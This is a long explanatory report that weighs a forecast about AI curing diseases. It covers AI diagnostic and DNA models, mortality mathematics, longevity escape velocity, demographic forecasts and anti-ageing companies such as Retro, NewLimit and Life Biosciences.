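Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in the spring of 2026, as chair of OpenAI's non-profit arm, that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That sum covers life sciences, jobs, community programmes and what the Foundation calls AI resilience, so medicine gets only part of it. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion, with no published end date, to curing diseases and AI resilience together. Common estimates of the cost of bringing one new drug to market, including the cost of failed drugs, range from $1 billion to more than $2 billion.

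The Foundation's health programme has three parts. In Alzheimer's disease, it wants to map how the disease develops, find biomarkers (measurable signs of the disease, such as in blood) and look for approved drugs that might help. In public data, it pays for open datasets and sometimes opens closed ones. Its work on deadly and neglected diseases was due to start with a workshop. Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, runs the programme.

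These are sensible choices. Good biomarkers could shorten trials, because researchers could see a drug working before patients felt any different. But datasets and workshops take many years to produce benefits. Apart from approved drugs with new uses, nothing on the list is likely to reach a patient by May 2028, and someone who expected cures on Brockman's schedule would be unlikely to draw up this plan.

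### Evo 2 and gene editing

Evo 2, the DNA model that Brockman helped to build, works on the same principle as a chatbot. During training it predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it, and an algorithm corrects it after each attempt. Some of its layers detect short patterns, and others connect letters that are far apart. The training data doesn't mark where the genes are, but the model can still learn a good deal because evolution tends to keep sequences that work and remove those that don't.

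This gives researchers a way to judge a mutation. They have the model calculate how probable the normal sequence is, and how probable it is with the mutation, and then compare the two:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(normal sequence)

A strongly negative score means the mutation makes the sequence look unlike those that evolution usually keeps, so the mutation is more likely to be harmful. The method needs no patient data.

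The Arc Institute's 2026 update, *Evo 2*, describes how other researchers have used the model and lists Brockman as a co-author of the *Nature* paper. Zhu and colleagues applied the model to APOE, a gene known to influence the risk of Alzheimer's, and found that its scores reflected how much each variant might contribute to that risk. Jiang and colleagues used it to classify genetic variants in farm animals. It scored 0.921 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The score fell to 0.844 when they compared only variants of the same type, which suggests that part of the higher score came from recognising the type.

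Evo 2 can also write DNA. After extra training on related viruses, it designed complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers built and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 worked, inhibiting their target bacteria and leaving unrelated strains alone. The success rate was under 6 per cent, but a laboratory can discard the failures, and 16 new working viruses are a remarkable result. Phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. Such a treatment would suit a short deadline better than most, because an infection clears or gets worse within days. Still, these phages have only 11 genes and have not been tested in patients.

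In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude helped researchers find a possible gene-editing mechanism. If it holds up, it could become a valuable tool, but turning it into a treatment could take years. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing method, to cut DNA where they wanted, and a regulator first approved a CRISPR therapy in late 2023.

### Diagnosis

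The most striking recent evidence in Brockman's favour is a study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October, two weeks before his talk. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented the study, in which researchers turned 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. A doctor or an AI system began with a little information, asked questions, ordered tests and then named the disease. This is harder than a written exam and closer to real practice, because the important facts don't arrive all at once.

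MAI-DxO got 83 per cent of the cases right. Doctors got 22 per cent right when they worked from memory and 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and search the internet, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

The system has one language model play five doctors, as 凤凰网 explained. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that help distinguish between the possible diseases. The third argues against the diagnosis the others are starting to favor. The fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the work.

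One case shows why the arguing helps. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on the nerves, ordered test after test and never found the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, and proposed scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed. Scurvy is cheap and easy to cure, so a patient like this mainly needs the right diagnosis.

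The comparison favors the machine, however. The doctors were generalists, and 박 relayed an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would handle cases like these in a real hospital. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) rightly specifies "generalist". The journal's cases were also all unusual enough to publish. A tool that is very good at spotting scurvy might cause trouble in a clinic where most tired patients have no disease.

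The bigger gap is that the simulation involved no patients, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out that it did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, in the emergency department and on the wards. That study could easily report results before May 2028.

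### Is the forecast likely to come true?

Someone defending Brockman could point out that he cautioned the full impact would take longer, and that millions of people already bring health questions to ChatGPT. If better models lead even a small fraction of them to a correct diagnosis, an existing treatment or a suitable trial, more people will benefit than from most new drugs. The models are also improving quickly, so anyone judging by the tools of 2026 may underestimate those of 2028. AI companies are also adding drug candidates, and Insilico alone has named 31, of which 13 have permission to start human trials. Several AI-discovered drugs could produce good phase 2 results within the period, even if none reaches a pharmacy.

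This is a good argument, and it makes a weak version of the forecast quite likely to come true. But it shifts the forecast from "the curing of diseases" to treatments that already exist. If Brockman was promising new cures, the evidence is against him. Any drug that can win approval within 18 months dates from before the current models. Faster design doesn't change this, because design was never the longest part of developing a drug. OpenAI may well be right to hope for better drug targets. If so, the proof will be a higher share of drugs passing phase 2 and phase 3 trials in the 2030s.

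So by May 2028 there will probably be clear progress in diagnosis and in early research, and no disease that AI has cured.

A few results would support his claim in a stronger sense. The most achievable is a randomised study showing that patients recover more often, or get the right diagnosis sooner, when their doctors use an AI tool. The Boston study may provide this if it includes a fair comparison group. Another would be a successful trial of an approved drug in a disease for which an AI model first suggested it. A third would be a drug from the current generation of models that clearly helps patients in a phase 2 trial of a few hundred people. That would be unusually quick, and the project would need to have been well under way before Brockman spoke. Faster recruitment would also count, for example if Insilico filled its trial in a year because software had found the patients. AI has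 so far done little to speed up that part of medicine.

Some other news wouldn't fulfill the forecast, though people will be tempted to say it does. The most obvious example would be zasocitinib's approval, which anyone reading about its phase 3 results could have predicted. Large investments and high scores on biology tests wouldn't count either, since both had already happened by November 2026 without curing anyone.

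## What would have to change for death to become a choice

If nobody died of cancer, life expectancy in a rich country would rise by about three years. So AI could cure a major disease, as Brockman forecast, and death would still be almost as unavoidable as it is now.

Medicine could lower death rates in several ways. It could cure particular diseases, which would remove some causes of death and leave the rest. It could slow ageing, so that a person's risk of dying rises more slowly with age. It could also stop ageing, so that the risk stays the same from year to year. But death would be fully a choice only if every unwanted death were prevented, and medicine can't do that alone.

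The writer Bryan Appleyard called people "medically immortal" if disease and age can no longer kill them. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes him as saying that "plainly we can still be killed." If Brockman meant "choice" in the narrower sense, he was talking about medical immortality.

### How the risk of dying rises with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In modern notation, the Gompertz law is

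m(x) = a·exp(bx)

Here m(x) is the mortality rate at age x, a sets the overall level, and b sets how steeply the rate climbs. The rate doubles every (ln 2)/b years. In most modern populations that is about eight years, which makes b about 0.087.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of 30-year-olds die within a year. If that rate doubles every eight years, it is 0.2 per cent at 38, 0.8 per cent at 54, 3.2 per cent at 70 and 12.8 per cent at 86. A person's risk at 70 is twice what it was at 62, even if they have felt much the same throughout.

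The law doesn't describe children, whose death rates fall after infancy, and it becomes unreliable among the very old. *Separating the signal from the noise* (2017) compared several formulas on 360 groups of people, each born in the same country and period, and none fitted them all. Death rates seem to climb more slowly at extreme ages and may level off. *Rescheduled, not redefined* (2026) reports that the age at which this happens has risen by an average of 0.46 years with each successive birth year among Japanese women, and by 0.20 among French women. Even a level death rate can be so high that few people survive for long. If half of a group die every year, only one in eight is alive after three years.

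For most adult ages the law works well, and it gives a quick way to see what a medical advance is worth. If medicine halved the death rate at every adult age, a 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has now. Everyone would gain about eight years, and after that the risk would climb as steeply as before. More generally, preventing a share c of deaths at every age gains roughly

−ln(1 − c)/b years.

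### Curing one disease

The classic paper on this subject, *In search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990), calculated how far American death rates would have to fall to produce life expectancies from 80 to 120 years. As a rough guide, the formula above gives a fall of 58 per cent at every age for ten extra years of life, and almost 99 per cent for fifty.

Demographers use a cause-elimination life table to estimate how much a single cure would add to life expectancy. They start with the death rates at each age, remove the deaths from one disease, and recalculate how many people survive to every later age. The official *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) put the chance of eventually dying of heart disease at 31 per cent and of cancer at 22 per cent. Ending heart disease would have added almost four years to life expectancy at birth,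 and ending cancer more than three. The Gompertz formula gives 4.3 and 2.9 years. These are slightly off because cancer kills more people in middle age, when they have more years left to lose.

Newer estimates of the gain from ending cancer are similar. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, calculated 3.25 years for Germany and cited a Dutch estimate of about four. For China, *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* gives a smaller gain from ending cancer and a much larger one from ending cardiovascular disease, which includes strokes as well as heart disease.

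| Population | Deaths removed | Years added to life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999–2001 | Heart disease | Almost 4 |
| United States, 1999–2001 | Cancer | More than 3 |
| Germany, 2014 | Cancer | 3.25 |
| Netherlands, 2009 | Cancer | 3.6 for girls, 4.1 for boys |
| China, 2019 | Cardiovascular disease | 8.13 |
| China, 2019 | Cancer | 2.68 |
| China, 2019 | Respiratory disease | 0.88 |
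| China, 2019 | Diabetes | 0.24 |
| World, 2022 | Cancer, ages 30 to 69 only | 1.16 |

The world figure comes from *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025). It excludes cancer deaths at age 70 or later, which are about half of the total.

The gains are small because most people who die of cancer are old, and a cure doesn't make them younger. A woman of 78 who survives a tumour still has the heart, arteries and brain of a 78-year-old, and one of them will probably kill her before long. The people who would have died of cancer gain much more than the average. If they make up 22 per cent of Americans and the whole population gains three years on average, each of them gains about 14 years.

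Cures become more valuable in combination, since survivors have fewer other diseases left to die from. By the Gompertz formula, ending both heart disease and cancer would add 8.7 years of life, compared with 7.2 if the separate gains are added together. But even with many more cures, the risk of death would still rise steeply with age. Preventing nine out of ten deaths at every age would add about 27 years.

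These tables assume that removing one disease leaves the risk from the others unchanged, so they can overestimate or underestimate the gain. A person saved from cancer may be frailer than others of the same age, which would make the real gain smaller. A treatment that works on something the diseases share, such as ageing, would gain much more.

### Slowing ageing, or stopping it

In the Gompertz law, a cure lowers a and slower ageing lowers b, and the two have very different effects on lifespan. The figures below all start from a 0.1 per cent risk of death at age 30 and give the age by which half of a group of 30-year-olds would have died.

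| What medicine achieves | Risk after age 30 | Half have died by age |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Doubles every 8 years | 77 |
| Half of deaths prevented at every age | Starts at 0.05 per cent, doubles every 8 years | 85 |
| Ageing at half speed | Doubles every 16 years | 109 |
| Ageing stopped at 30 | Stays at 0.1 per cent | 723 |

If people aged at half speed, a 142-year-old would have the same death rate as an 86-year-old in the first row. The extra years needn't be years of illness. According to *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slower ageing, people would have far less age-related disease at any given age.

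If ageing stops completely, b is zero and only a constant yearly risk, h, remains. The share of people still alive after t years is exp(−ht), the average remaining life is 1/h years, and half the people have died after (ln 2)/h years.

A good value for h is the death rate of children of about ten, who are past the dangers of infancy and have hardly begun to age. In official US figures, about 15 of every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 die in a year, so h is 0.00015. People who kept that risk for ever would live another 6,700 years on average, and half would die within 4,600 years. About 86 per cent would reach their thousandth year, but a world of eight billion people would still have 1.2 million deaths a year, almost all of them unwanted.

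Children have adults looking after them, though, and they don't drive. Accidents killed 66.5 of every 100,000 Americans of all ages in 2023. If accidents were the only cause of death and stayed at that rate, the average remaining life would be about 1,500 years and the median about 1,040. Nearly half of those deaths were drug poisonings, and without them the average would be about 2,700 years. Many of the others were old people who fell, and people whose bones stayed young would survive more falls. Adding murder, at the 2023 rate of about 7 per 100,000, would reduce the 1,500-year average to about 1,360.

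These figures are not predictions, because no accident rate stays the same for a thousand years. People who could live for millennia might avoid risks such as riding motorcycles, while a single war or pandemic could kill more people than centuries of ordinary accidents. The calculation does show that if ageing stopped, people would live very long lives but still die, mostly without choosing to.

The age at which ageing stops also matters a great deal. In the example above, the yearly risk at 78 is 6.4 per cent. A treatment that held a 78-year-old's risk at that level would give her about 16 more years on average, which is welcome but far short of immortality. Old people would need a treatment that made them biologically younger, which is harder and which some of the longevity companies are attempting.

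### Longevity escape velocity

Treatments don't have to stop ageing in one step if they keep improving fast enough. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey made this argument in a short essay. *Escape Velocity* (2004) compares an ageing person to someone who has jumped off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the jumper further and further from the ground.

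De Grey called the threshold "actuarial escape velocity", now usually called longevity escape velocity. It is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. He noted that in the age range where most people die, each extra year of age raises the death rate by about 10 per cent. Death rates at every age therefore have to fall by about 10 per cent a year to offset that rise.

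A woman of 60 might have a 1 per cent risk of dying within a year. At 61, her risk would normally be 1.1 per cent. But if medicine cut death rates at all ages by 9 per cent during that year, her risk would be 1.1 × 0.91, or almost exactly 1 per cent. If the same thing happened every year, her risk would stay at about 1 per cent, and she could expect to live another 100 years on average.

A man who is 80 when this progress begins starts with an annual risk of death of about 6.7 per cent, and if it stays there he can expect only about 15 more years. Someone who is 30 starts at about 0.06 per cent and can expect around 1,700. A small difference in age when the treatments arrive becomes a huge difference in lifespan, which is why de Grey could claim that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

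If death rates fall by 10 per cent a year instead of 9, the 60-year-old's risk of dying shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Her risks over all future years then add up to a finite total, and she has about a 37 per cent chance of never dying. Only this version of the calculation gives some people endless life, and it requires accidents and murders to become 10 per cent rarer every year forever. If accidents stay at their 2023 rate, her life expectancy is below 1,500 years however good medicine becomes.

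De Grey imagined this happening in stages. The first treatments might extend healthy life by 30 per cent, giving the people who took them another 20 years. In that time, researchers would develop better treatments that added another 30 per cent, and so on. The plan requires a long series of successes, each in time for the people kept alive by the last. But the first treatments might repair the easiest damage and leave the hardest, in which case the next ones would take longer than 20 years to develop. De Grey assumed that progress could continue indefinitely, and in his essay he gave little reason for this beyond his confidence that well-funded science speeds up after an early success.

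As a test, he predicted that with enough money, researchers would probably be able within ten years to triple the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their lives. No one had done this when the ten years ended in 2014.

### Comparing escape velocity with the record

Escape velocity requires life expectancy to rise by at least one year per year, and it has never risen nearly that fast for long. *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (Patricio and Baudisch, 2026) found that the highest female life expectancy recorded in any country each year has risen by an average of 0.18 years per year since 1836, less than a fifth of the required rate.

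Even this comparison is generous, because much of the rise came from saving children. In Sweden, according to *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026), the extra risk of death in early life reduced women's life expectancy by 4.28 years in 1900, 0.49 in 1950 and 0.004 (about a day and a half) in 2020. That gain can't be repeated, and it doesn't help adults avoid ageing.

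Remaining life expectancy among older people is the better measure. In the United States, remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from about 12 years in 1900 to 19.5 in 2023, an average gain of about 0.06 years per calendar year. Escape velocity at that age would require a gain of one year per year, which is about 16 times as fast as progress over a period that included the introduction of antibiotics, heart surgery and statins.

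Official-style forecasts don't include such a jump. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* projects that world life expectancy will rise by 4.6 years between 2022 and 2050. Its most favourable scenario, which combines several large improvements in public health, adds another 5.3 years. The combined gain averages about 0.35 years per calendar year, and much of it is in poorer countries that are catching up.

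### Are the gains slowing down?

Demographers have argued for decades about whether even the old pace can last. S. Jay Olshansky, who led the 1990 paper, is the best-known pessimist. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and three colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the world's longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. They counted a gain of 0.3 years per year as "radical" life extension, which is less than a third of escape velocity.

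Olshansky's team found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), average life expectancy rose over the period but maximum lifespan did not. Deaths were bunching into a narrower range of ages, with people "crowding closer to the limit", as the longevity doctor Peter Attia put it. The team thought it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men would ever reach 100. All this holds unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself, a caveat of the team's that sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* includes in its German summary.

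A different team reached a similar conclusion in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025), which forecasts the average lifespan of generations born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Unlike ordinary life expectancy, a generation's average includes any improvements that come during its lifetime.

Among people born from 1900 to 1938, the highest average lifespan in any country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods in one study gave slower gains, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no generation averaged 100 in any of the forecasts.

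More than half of the slowdown came from deaths before the age of five, which are already so rare in rich countries that there is almost nothing left to gain. This part of the slowdown therefore doesn't depend on a forecast. When the team doubled the assumed future pace of improvement at all ages, the average gain in Switzerland rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier generations.

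The forecasts for older ages are less reliable. When the team used five of its methods to predict how long people born between 1919 and 1938 would live, most of whose deaths are already on record, one method's predictions were too low by an average of 2.4 years. That error would explain 79 per cent of the slowdown the same method predicts for the first 20 of the later generations. For the most accurate method, the figure was 13 per cent. The slowdown is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

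Patricio and Baudisch disagree with the pessimists about the record. They used a statistical model of the gain in each year to test whether the average gain or its variability had changed since 1836. Yearly gains had clearly become much steadier, but they put the probability that the average had changed at only 7 per cent. They argue that a run of steady, ordinary years can look like a slowdown on a graph because the big jumps have gone.

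That 7 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The published settings imply that the model started with a probability of only about 12 per cent for a change in the average. The data lowered the figure a little, but most of the confidence came from the starting assumptions. The result is a good reason not to infer a biological limit from a bend in a graph, but a weak reason to believe that the old pace continues.

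For pensions, this dispute matters a great deal. For the death claim it hardly matters, because the optimists are defending 0.18 years per year.

### Can the past rule out a treatment for ageing?

The best reply to the pessimists is that their forecasts extend trends from a time when nobody treated ageing. Blagosklonny (2021) pointed out in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that restricted diets, the drug rapamycin and genetic changes lengthen maximum lifespan in animals. Human medicine has treated diseases one at a time, so it is not surprising that the record human lifespan has remained at 122 years since Jeanne Calment died in 1997.

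Similar forecasts have been too pessimistic before, which is a reason for some caution about these. The 1990 paper by Olshansky and colleagues held that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed another 35 years without a breakthrough in controlling ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996, as Oeppen and Vaupel noted in *Broken limits to life expectancy* (2002), though no such breakthrough had occurred. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026), Bonnet, Alliger, Camarda and colleagues recalled that many experts in the 1960s believed death rates had little further to fall, because rich countries had beaten most infections. Enormous progress against heart disease and strokes followed. They thought a similar surprise was possible, perhaps from progress against cancer or dementia. Camarda also worked on the forecasts of slower gains, so the two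 views are compatible.

Optimists have been wrong too. In 1990, some predicted that biomedical science would soon make death rates fall much faster. Olshansky checked ten years later and told Haycock, a BioWorld reporter, that rates in Japan, France and the United States had fallen too slowly to support that prediction.

The reply refutes the claim that demography has proved radical life extension impossible. Olshansky's team and the 2025 forecasters both allow for a medical breakthrough, so few serious demographers make that claim. But the reply also undermines a common argument that lives will get longer, which is that life expectancy has been rising for two centuries and AI will speed up the rise. Patricio and Baudisch cite earlier work by Patricio on 12 populations, which found no lasting change in the rate at which individuals age. If that is right, all the progress so far has come from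 lowering a, by preventing or postponing deaths, and b has barely changed. A treatment for ageing would be a new kind of progress, so the past rise in life expectancy is poor evidence that one is coming.

The animal evidence is more relevant, but the gains may be proportionally smaller in humans. De Grey, an optimist about extending life, argued that long-lived species gain proportionally less from the effects of a restricted diet, and that humans might get about the same number of extra years as a short-lived animal, rather than the same percentage. A mouse lives for two or three years, so a 30 per cent gain is less than one year. He put his hopes in repairing damage instead, for which there was much less evidence.

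If a treatment slowed human ageing, researchers could find out within about a decade of starting a trial. Suppose it halved the speed of ageing in people of 70 whose yearly risk of dying was 3.2 per cent. Eight years later their risk would be 4.5 per cent instead of 6.4, a difference that a trial with several thousand volunteers could detect. Such a result would show that a treatment had changed b in humans for the first time. To learn whether they had reached escape velocity, researchers would have to see whether each later treatment arrived in time.

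## The companies trying to slow or reverse ageing

No company has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people. Investors have still committed roughly $7 billion to five of the best-known firms that are trying, about nine-tenths of it before ChatGPT came out. The industry therefore predates the current excitement about AI, although OpenAI's chief executive is one of its main backers.

### Five companies and their backers

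Google's co-founder Larry Page began funding Calico, short for California Life Company, in 2013. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), *Time* then asked on its cover whether Google could "solve death". Google and the drug company AbbVie later committed up to $3.5 billion to their joint work at Calico. A 2018 Calico study of records of thousands of naked mole-rats, rodents that can live past 30, found that their risk of dying hardly rose with age. If that is right, b in the Gompertz law is close to zero in at least one mammal. Calico's medicines have been more conventional. The best known, fosigotifator, was for the nerve disease ALS, and it failed to slow the disease in a trial that reported in January 2025.

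Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion, part of it reportedly from Jeff Bezos. National Geographic described it as probably the largest bioscience start-up ever. On its *About* page, Altos describes its mission as reversing disease and injury "through cell rejuvenation". It has no known human trials.

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, co-founded NewLimit. In 2026 NewLimit raised $435 million from investors including Founders Fund, Thrive Capital and the venture arm of the drug company Eli Lilly. It plans its first human trial for 2027. Fierce Biotech's *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M* reported that the company had expected to need several more years, until it found a promising candidate in its data at the end of 2025.

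Sam Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which wants to add ten years to healthy human life. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Retro was raising $1 billion to test three drugs. Sixteen months later, Retro Biosciences' *Next Phase* (2026) announced only the "initial close" of a funding round. The round, led by 4P Capital, valued the company at $1.8 billion before the new money. CURE (2026), which tracks longevity funding, lists the amount raised as undisclosed.

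Retro's drug RTR242 has reached human trials, and Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial* reported that the first volunteer took it in 2025. The drug is meant to restore lysosomes, the parts of a cell that break down waste, and Retro hopes to use it first against Alzheimer's disease. The profile *Retro Biosciences* explains that the approach is based on animal studies, in which drugs that speed up this waste disposal slowed the build-up of two harmful proteins, beta-amyloid and tau, in the brain. Many drugs have helped mice with a version of Alzheimer's and then failed in people, so the animal results justify running the trial but are only weak evidence that RTR242 will work.

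Life Biosciences is much smaller, but it has the most advanced test of rejuvenation. It raised $80 million in April 2026. Its cash will last until the third quarter of 2027, according to a conference listing from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association.

| Company | Main backers | What it is working on | Human trials by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calico | Google's parent company, AbbVie | Biology of ageing, drugs for particular diseases | Yes, for diseases such as ALS |
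| Altos Labs | Reportedly Jeff Bezos, among others | Cell rejuvenation | None known |
| NewLimit | Brian Armstrong, Founders Fund | Making old liver cells younger | Planned for 2027 |
| Retro Biosciences | Sam Altman, 4P Capital | A pill for Alzheimer's, cell therapies, reprogramming | Phase 1 of the pill, since 2025 |
| Life Biosciences | Private investors | Making old nerve cells in the eye younger | Phase 1, since spring 2026 |

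These sums are weak evidence that the science works, because almost every adult would want a treatment for ageing, and so even a small chance of success can justify a high price. If the treatment would be worth $300 billion, a 1 per cent chance of getting it is worth $3 billion. Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) gives NewLimit's valuation as $3.1 billion, though no one has yet taken its drug. Nearly all the companies could fail even if all their investors are acting sensibly.

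### What happened to Unity Biotechnology

Unity Biotechnology, whose backers included Bezos and the investor Peter Thiel, failed. It aimed to kill senescent cells, which are damaged cells that have stopped dividing but stay in the body and inflame the tissue around them by releasing certain substances. They build up with age. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that the median lifespan of genetically altered mice rose by about 25 per cent when a drug triggered the death of many of these cells.

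Unity went public in 2018. It chose knee arthritis as its first disease because senescent cells collect in worn joints and doctors can inject a drug directly into them. In August 2020 it announced that, in a phase 2 trial of 183 patients, those given the drug were in no less pain after 12 weeks than those given a placebo. Unity dropped the drug and turned to eye disease, where its next candidate also missed its main goal, in 2025. The company then dismissed its staff and began to wind down.

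Unity's failure doesn't necessarily mean that senescent cells don't matter in human ageing. The drug may have killed too few of them, or knee pain may have some other cause. Unity had picked a single disease because it couldn't test ageing directly, and that choice made any result hard to interpret. Even a success would have been ambiguous, since a drug can relieve a sore knee without making anyone live longer.

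### How cellular reprogramming works

Altos, NewLimit, Retro and Life Biosciences all work on some form of cellular reprogramming, which means switching on certain genes to return an old cell to a younger state. A skin cell and a nerve cell from the same person have nearly identical DNA, but they differ because different genes are switched on in each. Chemical tags on the DNA and its packaging, together called the epigenome, help keep those settings in place. The tags shift with age, and some genes that should be inactive become active, or the reverse.

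In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found that four proteins, now known as the Yamanaka factors, could undo the settings in mouse skin cells. The proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, are transcription factors, which attach to DNA and turn genes on or off. Together they turned an adult cell into a cell very like one from an early embryo, able to become any tissue in the body. Yamanaka shared a Nobel prize for this in 2012.

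This goes much too far for someone who wants to be younger. The factors remove the signs of age, but they also remove the settings that made the cell a skin cell. A heart muscle cell that returned fully to an embryonic state would stop beating and start to multiply. Embryonic cells divide without limit, and in an adult body they grow into teratomas, tumours that can contain a jumble of tissues such as gut, muscle and bone. In 2013 a Spanish team switched on all four factors throughout the bodies of living mice, and the mice developed teratomas in several organs.

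In partial reprogramming, researchers switch the factors on for a few days or weeks and then off again, hoping that the cell gets younger before it loses its specialised identity. Many also leave out MYC. It is linked to uncontrolled growth, so leaving it out should make tumours less likely, according to Longevity.Technology's *FDA clears first human trial of epigenetic reprogramming therapy*.

Some evidence suggests that cells can become younger before they permanently lose their identity. In 2022 a team at the Babraham Institute in Cambridge exposed skin cells from middle-aged people to the four factors for 13 days. The cells lost much of their identity during the treatment but later went back to behaving like skin cells, and by the team's measures they were about 30 years younger. The temporary loss does no harm in a dish, but it could kill a person if it happened in the heart.

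Whether any of this could reverse ageing depends on what causes ageing. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, a co-founder of Life Biosciences, thinks it comes largely from "the loss of epigenetic information, not irreversible damage", as he said when Life Biosciences (2026) announced its first patient. If he is right, old cells still hold the instructions for working like young ones, and resetting their tags could let them use those instructions again. But old bodies also have mutated DNA and stiffened proteins outside the cells, and some of their cells have died. Resetting the tags can't bring back a dead neuron. De Grey thinks this damage is the main problem, so he plans to repair it piece by piece. Both could be partly right, in which case reprogramming would help some tissues a good deal, but people would still die of the damage it can't repair.

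### What reprogramming has done in animals

The field's boom began with a 2016 result from the Salk Institute in California. Researchers there used mice with a genetic defect that resembles fast ageing and kills them within months. They switched the four factors on for two days a week, and the mice lived about 30 per cent longer than untreated ones, without tumours. Because the defect is not the same as normal ageing, the team could not tell whether normal mice would benefit.

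The San Diego company Rejuvenate Bio later tested the approach in normal mice that were already very old, at 124 weeks. It gave them the genes for three factors, without MYC, and switched these on every other week. Untreated mice lived a median of 8.9 more weeks, and treated mice 18.5. The headline figure was the 109 per cent increase in remaining life. Median total lifespan rose from about 133 weeks to 142.5, or 7 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one better shows how much the treatment delayed death.

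Reprogramming has yet to extend the lives of normal mice much more than existing drugs do. In 2009 American researchers reported that rapamycin, an old drug for transplant patients, raised the age by which 90 per cent of mice had died. The increase was 14 per cent for females and 9 per cent for males, even though the researchers started treatment when the mice were 20 months old, roughly equivalent to a person of 60. The reprogramming study used a different measure, so this is only a rough comparison.

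Its results against damage in one organ are more impressive. Sinclair's laboratory reported in 2020 that three factors made damaged optic nerves in mice grow new fibres. Mice with a form of glaucoma, in which pressure had harmed the nerve, regained about half the sharpness of vision they had lost. Life Biosciences then tested the treatment on monkeys with optic nerve injuries, and Hutton (2024) reported that their visual function improved.

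### The first patients

Life Biosciences' treatment, ER-100, uses a harmless virus to carry the genes for OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4 into cells. The genes are active only while the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic. The treatment targets the retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. Glaucoma kills these cells, and existing treatments lower the pressure in the eye but don't restore lost sight.

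A patient in Glendale, California, received the first injection. National Geographic dates it to April 2026 and describes Sinclair watching as the doctor injected the man's left eye. The company announced it on 9 June, which is probably why Axios wrote in June that the first treatment had happened "last week".

The eye is a sensible place to begin because it is small and closed off, and the immune system reacts less strongly there. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing and co-founded a preventive medicine company, said in *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high" with reprogramming in general, but that problems in an eye are less likely to threaten a patient's life.

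The first results came in October. *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой* (Лищук, 2026) gives the fullest account. Three people with glaucoma received the lowest dose in one eye and took doxycycline for 56 days, along with a steroid to prevent inflammation. None had a serious side effect. Two of the three did better on a standard visual field test, in which patients stare straight ahead and press a button when they see a faint light at one of several dozen points. In those two, at least 28 per cent of the points improved by more than four decibels, meaning the patient could detect a light about two and a half times fainter than before.

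Any regained vision would be remarkable in glaucoma, but Park (2026) was right to put "may" in the headline *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. The trial has no placebo group, and people get better at visual field tests with practice. At badly damaged points, the same patient's score can also vary by several decibels from one visit to the next. A count of the points that got worse would help to show whether the gains were more than noise.

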